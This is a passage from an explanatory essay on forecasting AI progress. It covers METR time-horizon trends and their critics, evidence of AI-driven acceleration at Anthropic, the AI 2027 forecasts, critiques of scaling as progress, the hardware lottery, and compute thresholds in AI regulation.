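The choice of period alone moves the date by more than a year. Requiring greater reliability delays it further. With β at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so reaching 80% success on month-long tasks takes two more doublings than reaching 50%, or another 178 to 414 days. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simpler model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task. In that model, the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, so reaching 99% takes six more doublings than reaching 50%, or another one and a half to three and a half years.

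The starting point is uncertain too. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models could do almost all of its tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month.

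METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a month of work in two doublings, or about seven months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, that would be about April 2027, almost three years before the deadline that Kwa and colleagues gave.

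### Do the hours keep their meaning?

Critics have objected to the vertical axis more than the slope. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, praises METR's tasks but calls the measure arbitrary, because the time people take to answer a question depends on its length, their knowledge, their tools and much else. Marcus and Davis think one could assemble two sets of questions, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, such that GPT-4 would get half of each right. They also ask where songwriting would go on the axis, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent years on "Hallelujah".

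METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) partly answers this by reporting that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, so the axis does track difficulty within this collection. If another collection merely multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same but the forecast date would change. The two imaginary sets differ by a factor of 40, or 5.3 doublings, which would shift the date by 474 days at the fastest rate in the table and about three years at the slowest.

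Equal steps on the axis may not mean equal increases in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

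Progress sped up where the tasks were getting harder, so the flat stretch can't explain the acceleration. The horizons Lee lists rose from 4 minutes (GPT-4) to 40 minutes (o1) in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. They then rose to 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time in the second period was only 4.8 months.

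Another doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that all of them are scored automatically, that none involves other agents, and that mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also thinks the sample of people who supplied the timings is small and biased. METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. Its human testers come to each task with little background, like new hires, and it says that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

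Measurements inside AI companies show how large the gap between extended trends and real work could be. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend using the capabilities index gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured, because someone who knows a codebase may do a task up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four for other causes, such as messier work.

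Despite the gap, agents appear to be getting better at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done in March on tasks half as long. The task length they could manage at a 23% success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam found slow growth at an 80% success rate, and both findings can be true if agents are taking on longer tasks while still failing at many short ones. OpenAI's averages also cover large differences between kinds of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

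METR's new tasks include some that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of one week in software is therefore weak evidence of the horizon in work that needs judgement, which may be growing at a different rate or hardly at all. Epoch compared curves and found faster progress only where programs could check the answers.

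### Will the process stay the same?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called trend extrapolation baseless. They argued that processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s and airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, and that neither halt could have been predicted from the earlier trend line. In both cases, companies decided that further increases weren't worth the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none, and saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

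Anyone who stopped extending METR's line in 2024 would have badly underestimated progress over the next two years. The past trend helped predict the near future, so "baseless" was too strong. But Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a different process might have to take over. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning supplied much of the later growth, and models improved especially fast at coding, a field where the two had said models might learn from their own output. Their claim about scaling alone is still untested, since developers never relied on scaling alone. In November 2026 Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

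Other forecasters expect the opposite change, because AI will speed up AI research and each improvement will bring the next one sooner. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this feedback would need to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. At a fifth of the required strength, for example, 100 units of extra progress would lead to 20 more, then 4, then 0.8, and the total would never exceed 125. At the required strength, each round would add another 100, and above it the rounds would grow. Naam adds that he may be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

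Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the report METR produced after examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. METR estimates that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause it. In 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), Luisa Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but, in METR's view, can't explain why it has lasted.

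Outsiders can't check the most important step because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, including the reasoning behind much of the 80% figure. The underlying index also covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

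Even if METR is right that the line has become twice as steep, it is still a straight line, and compounding would require the slope to keep rising as the models improve. One break in the slope could be either a one-time increase or the start of a runaway process. The slope in 2027 could show which it was.

### What is the record?

Extrapolation has worked best over short distances and on measures close to the original data. The standard example is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). Besides the loss, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered the forecasts before training ended. They were accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. According to the report, some other abilities remained hard to predict.

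People who relied on judgement have often underestimated AI's progress on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6% on average, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

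Extending a line can also give dates that are too late. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. Based on data up to April 2026, the median forecast was that their time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by 2030. The paper estimates that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, so models may have reached the 2030 value within months. The range is wide because Astra can already do nearly all the tasks in the set.

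Forecasts about jobs have overestimated how soon AI would replace workers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training new ones, but radiologists are still working. He extrapolated to the whole job from progress in reading scans, the part of the job most like a benchmark.

The most detailed public forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, by a contributor to the scenario, says that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years was mostly right, though AI mastered the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he expected and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came. One good forecast is limited evidence, because many people made forecasts in 2021 and the successful ones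 get the attention afterwards.

The project has graded its own work. In February 2026 it found that progress had reached about 65 to 75% of the pace in the scenario. At that pace everything takes between a third and a half longer, so the human-level AI that the scenario placed in mid-2027 would arrive in 2028. Its actual forecasts moved much more:

| Date of forecast | What it expected |
|---|---|
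| April 2025 | AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028 |
| December 2025 | An automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034 |
| February 2026 | AGI between 2029 and 2032 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because their milestones differ, but the forecast dates first moved several years later and then came back to 2027. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese editor Isshiki (一色) attributes the later dates given in December 2025 to a new model that allowed for shortages of power, data centres and chips. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports the February range.

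The reversal in November came mainly from METR's study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, whose median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If METR's estimates are right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the original scenario, although benchmarks and other measures were behind it in February.

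A median forecast that moves three years because of one heavily redacted report is fragile, though the new date may still be right. In a model with feedback, a modest change in the feedback's strength moves the predicted date by years, so honest forecasters will have to revise often. Mowshowitz considers a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. He also notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

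### Why good benchmark forecasts don't settle the question

A correct forecast of a loss, an exam score or a time horizon shows that the trend continued, but not that AI becomes generally capable at the threshold the forecaster chose. Even if METR's time horizon reached 167 hours exactly on schedule, it could still be unclear whether a system with that horizon can run a school or choose a good research question.

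A forecast can extend the curve accurately and still misjudge the horizon at which an effect will appear. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* guessed in early 2026 that models with six-month horizons, or about 1,000 hours, would be enough to double the speed of AI companies' research. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October, when the best public model had a horizon of about 40 hours. Horizons had stayed close to the fast trend, but the speedup came at 1/25 of the guessed horizon, or 4.6 doublings early. However, Anthropic's internal models were better than its public ones, and not all of the speedup came from AI.

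Forecasts of general capability could err in the other direction. METR expects horizons to vary by several powers of ten across economically valuable tasks. Where the horizon is a thousandth of the one for software, AI would need about ten doublings to reach software's current horizon. If horizons in that work double at the same rate as in software, this would take about two and a half years at 89 days per doubling, or nearly six years at 207. A general system has to handle the kinds of work AI does worst, which forecasters have measured least. There is also no agreed scale for measuring competence across all kinds of work.

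A better test would be to have forecasters predict results on work that developers haven't trained for and programs can't grade. They could predict what share of AI-written changes the maintainers of unfamiliar software will accept, or when METR's staff will first find an AI-designed test useful. Extrapolation gives little help with the second prediction because the staff haven't found any useful so far, so there is no trend to extend.

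## Is size being mistaken for progress?

Forecasts based on scaling curves depend on what people chose to plot. Since before ChatGPT, critics have argued that AI researchers came to treat larger models as progress in themselves. They say this habit hides costs and takes resources away from other research, and some think it helps keep the scaling trend going. These objections can apply even when a curve is accurate.

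### What large models cost, and who can do without them

*Green AI* (2019) warned about the rising cost of larger models but granted that the spending still improved results, with diminishing returns. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked developers to weigh a model's expense and environmental impact before building it, and to select and document their training text instead of taking in everything on the web. Web text overrepresents dominant viewpoints, and nobody can say what a model has learned from a collection too large to document.

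Patel and Han's results also support selecting text carefully, but for a different reason. Developers mostly filter text to raise test scores, and they can't learn from that whose views are left in it.

*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) gives convincing examples of interesting problems that don't need large models. In one study, a simple weighted formula predicted seizures in people with epilepsy as well as a deep network did. A robot that could serve dishes used a vision network with only 11 million parameters. On the tables of data that businesses keep, models built from decision trees are faster and more accurate than neural networks.

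They also deny that scale drives improvement, but their evidence for this is weaker. They show that scores on several tasks level off as models grow, and that scores vary as much among models of similar size as between models of different sizes. Like Hooker's small models, this shows that other things matter too, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant. Their examples are also tasks with clear goals and suitable data, whereas large language models are most useful where nobody has prepared data for the task, as with the open mathematical problems of 2026. It can therefore make sense for a hospital to choose the simple formula and for a mathematician to pay for the largest model available.

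*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes from the paper that scaling should be neither the default nor opposed on principle. It recommends comparing every large model with simpler ones. Most scaling curves lack that comparison, so they don't show how much of a task a simpler method could already do.

The environmental objection concerns use as well as training. Varoquaux and colleagues estimate that within a few weeks of a popular chatbot's release, answering users has consumed more energy than training it did. Greater efficiency may not reduce total energy use. If the energy per answer falls to a fifth but people ask for ten times as many answers, consumption doubles.

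Another worry is that expensive models concentrate power in a few companies. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect diminishing returns to counter this. With the published Chinchilla constants, a developer with Gopher's compute budget reaches a loss of 1.93, and a rival with a thousand times as much compute reaches 1.77. If both then multiply their compute by a thousand, the gap shrinks from 0.16 to about 0.05.

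Gundlach and his co-authors argue that the gap in ability will shrink as well. That doesn't follow if small improvements near the floor bring large gains in ability, as Gwern and Pachocki believe. The smaller developer would also probably have to get its extra compute from one of the companies whose power worried Varoquaux and colleagues.

### One score for everybody

A scaling law measures quality with a single number. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that this becomes harder to justify as a system reaches more people. Test data reflects the people who produced it, and a larger collection will usually include more communities, which may disagree about what a good answer is. The risk that a single measure is wrong for some of them therefore grows with the data.

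Part of the problem is that averaging can hide a decline. Suppose 90% of a test comes from one community and 10% from another. If the first community's score rises from 70 to 80 while the second's falls from 60 to 50, the overall score rises from 69 to 77. Reporting the two scores separately would reveal the second community's decline.

Diaz and Madaio are more concerned about cases where communities would mark the same answer differently, so separate scores wouldn't help. They cite research on India, where unfair treatment is often based on caste and religion, whereas popular measures of fairness grew out of American discrimination law. A model could pass a test based on that law for every group the test covers and still treat people unfairly by caste.

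Their argument is conceptual, and they report no new experiments. They describe the gains from more data as "superlinear" when scaling laws show diminishing returns, but their argument doesn't depend on this. Their opening example, the "curse of multilinguality", is a more serious problem. Many languages share a model's limited capacity, and performance suffers in all of them. If limited capacity is the cause, larger models should ease the problem. A capable model can also adapt when a user explains what she wants.

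Communities have little to disagree about on some tests, such as those of mathematical proof, since a proof is either valid or not. The objection is strongest for work such as teaching or counselling, where people want different things from the same service. Researchers also have few scaling curves for this kind of work. Diaz and Madaio suggest letting affected communities choose what the vertical axis measures. They admit that the usual methods for settling such disagreements work better in a town hall than for a system with users all over the world.

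### Should general intelligence be the goal?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should not treat AGI, the supposed endpoint of the scaling curves, as its guiding goal. They warn of a "goal lottery", in which money, luck or circumstance leads a field to adopt a goal without good scientific or social reasons. One of their examples is OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work. They also cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a narrower test, under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits, so a system that greatly benefited people but could not earn that much would not qualify.

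One answer is to define AGI better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that careful definitions might avoid some of the problems. Hendrycks's and Burnell's definitions are specific enough that a system can fail to meet them, which weakens the complaint about vagueness. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to organising the field around any single goal, however well defined, and would spread computing resources over many specific goals. They are wary even of the ARC tests, because publicity can make a high score on any benchmark a goal in itself.

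A shared goal has underrated advantages. One large model can serve translators, programmers and students, none of whom could have paid for it alone. Whether this is worth the research that other fields lose depends partly on values, which scaling curves don't measure.

### How the chip industry kept to Moore's law

Belief in a trend can help produce it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted it would continue to do so. He later changed the period to two years. Hooker (2020) writes in *The Hardware Lottery* that Moore hoped the prediction would sell more chips.

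A new generation of chips needs lenses, chemicals, machines and design software from many companies, which have to start work years in advance. None of them gains much by being ready early if the others are late. A date that everyone believes in solves this problem. If the industry expects the next generation in two years, a supplier that plans for three will lose its customers, so everyone aims for two. From the 1990s, chip companies wrote the dates into shared roadmaps, which listed the problems they had to solve by each year to stay on schedule.

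If everyone had expected a three-year cycle, that might have come true instead. But expectations couldn't have produced a doubling every month, or kept clock speeds rising once faster chips ran too hot. The doubling was a real improvement in chips, and the industry partly chose its pace within limits set by physics and cost.

### Ideas that suited the hardware

Moore's law also influenced which ideas in computing succeeded. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Few companies would risk that on a specialised design when general-purpose processors would soon be faster anyway. Most kept improving the general-purpose ones, which are good at varied instructions but slow at the many simple multiplications that neural networks require.

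Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s. The field accepted these networks only decades later, after researchers had adapted graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker says that an idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Capsule networks, which were designed to represent how the parts of an image fit together, may have lost this lottery recently. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard neural networks. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on chips designed for them, and Hooker acknowledges that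 such questions are hard to answer.

The transformer may have benefited in the same way. During training it processes all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits graphics chips, while the older LSTM has to process them in order. But hardware can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer also did better in the comparison by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, which counted operations instead of hours, so speed gave it no direct advantage. Hardware may still have helped it indirectly, since researchers naturally do more tuning on a design that runs well on available chips.

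### How much of the AI trend comes from belief?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers and investors use scaling laws to guide major decisions. Companies buy chips because they expect larger models to be better. Those models then set records, which attract more money. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes a similar loop in which benchmarks, financial incentives and exaggerated claims keep research narrow. Varoquaux and colleagues add that reviewers ask for experiments too large for most universities, which pushes academics to rely on companies for compute.

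This loop can explain part of the growth in compute, and therefore part of any trend over time. In OpenAI's published record, for example, the slope over time seems to have depended on whether the company was focused on pre-training or on reasoning. The loop can't explain the scaling laws themselves, because expecting the loss to fall in a controlled run doesn't make it fall.

Scaling depends on customers as well as believers, and customers can pay for working software without having any opinion about scaling. The safety report notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were consistent with the scaling laws. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost.

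Some of the money is less independent, though. Varoquaux and colleagues cite a report that three large cloud companies supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. According to another source they cite, start-ups pass most of their early funding back to cloud providers. Sales between companies that invest in one another are weaker evidence of demand than sales to outsiders.

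The choice of benchmarks probably affects the direction of progress more than its speed. The gains on tasks that a program can grade are real, even though people chose which tasks to pursue. Unless skill at these tasks carries over to others, anyone who extends a curve of these gains to general capability is also predicting what developers will choose to work on next.

### Size as a legal test

Lawmakers have used size as a measure of danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times what Chinchilla used. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the developer's duties then include notifying the European Commission, testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. By their figures, an Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰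 operations a week, so about a thousand of them would take a year to reach 10²⁵.

These duties began to apply in August 2025. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the Commission can update the figure through a delegated act, without a full new law. In the United States, an October 2023 executive order set a federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California adopted 10²⁶ in its law on frontier models, with heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

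Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted". If methods become three times as efficient each year, developers can do with 10²⁴ FLOP what took 10²⁵ about two years earlier.

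Longer reasoning can also make up for less training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold might become as powerful as one above it, though extra reasoning stops helping at some point unless researchers find better ways to use it. Distillation is another way to stay below the threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that this might not work in Europe, because the Act also lets regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators.

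Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, but they defend it as a first filter, after which tests of the model should determine what precautions it needs. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model for regulators to test, and the company that supplies the chips can help to verify it. A threshold also spares small developers the expense. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar view and says that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

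This is a good answer to the objection that compute doesn't measure danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of efficiency. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, but a dangerous model below it may go entirely unnoticed, and better methods make that more likely each year. Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but would burden more small developers.

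*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, an AI developer that employed Hooker, suggests dynamic thresholds. One version would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. But if the largest run grew from 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer be covered, even though it had not become any safer.

Regulators also have to decide which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving out post-training, partly because it usually added only about 1% to the total. That reason is out of date, because if xAI spent as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, as its launch chart suggested, leaving out post-training would miss half the total. An explanatory passage in the AI Act also supports counting post-training and the production of synthetic data.

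Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 broke that pattern by surpassing GPT-4.5 with less training compute. But a threshold can still be useful without ranking models correctly, as long as the dangerous ones are above it. Regulators could check this by testing a sample of capable models just below the threshold. If those models often had the same dangerous abilities as the ones above, the threshold would be too high, or compute would no longer be a useful way to identify dangerous models.
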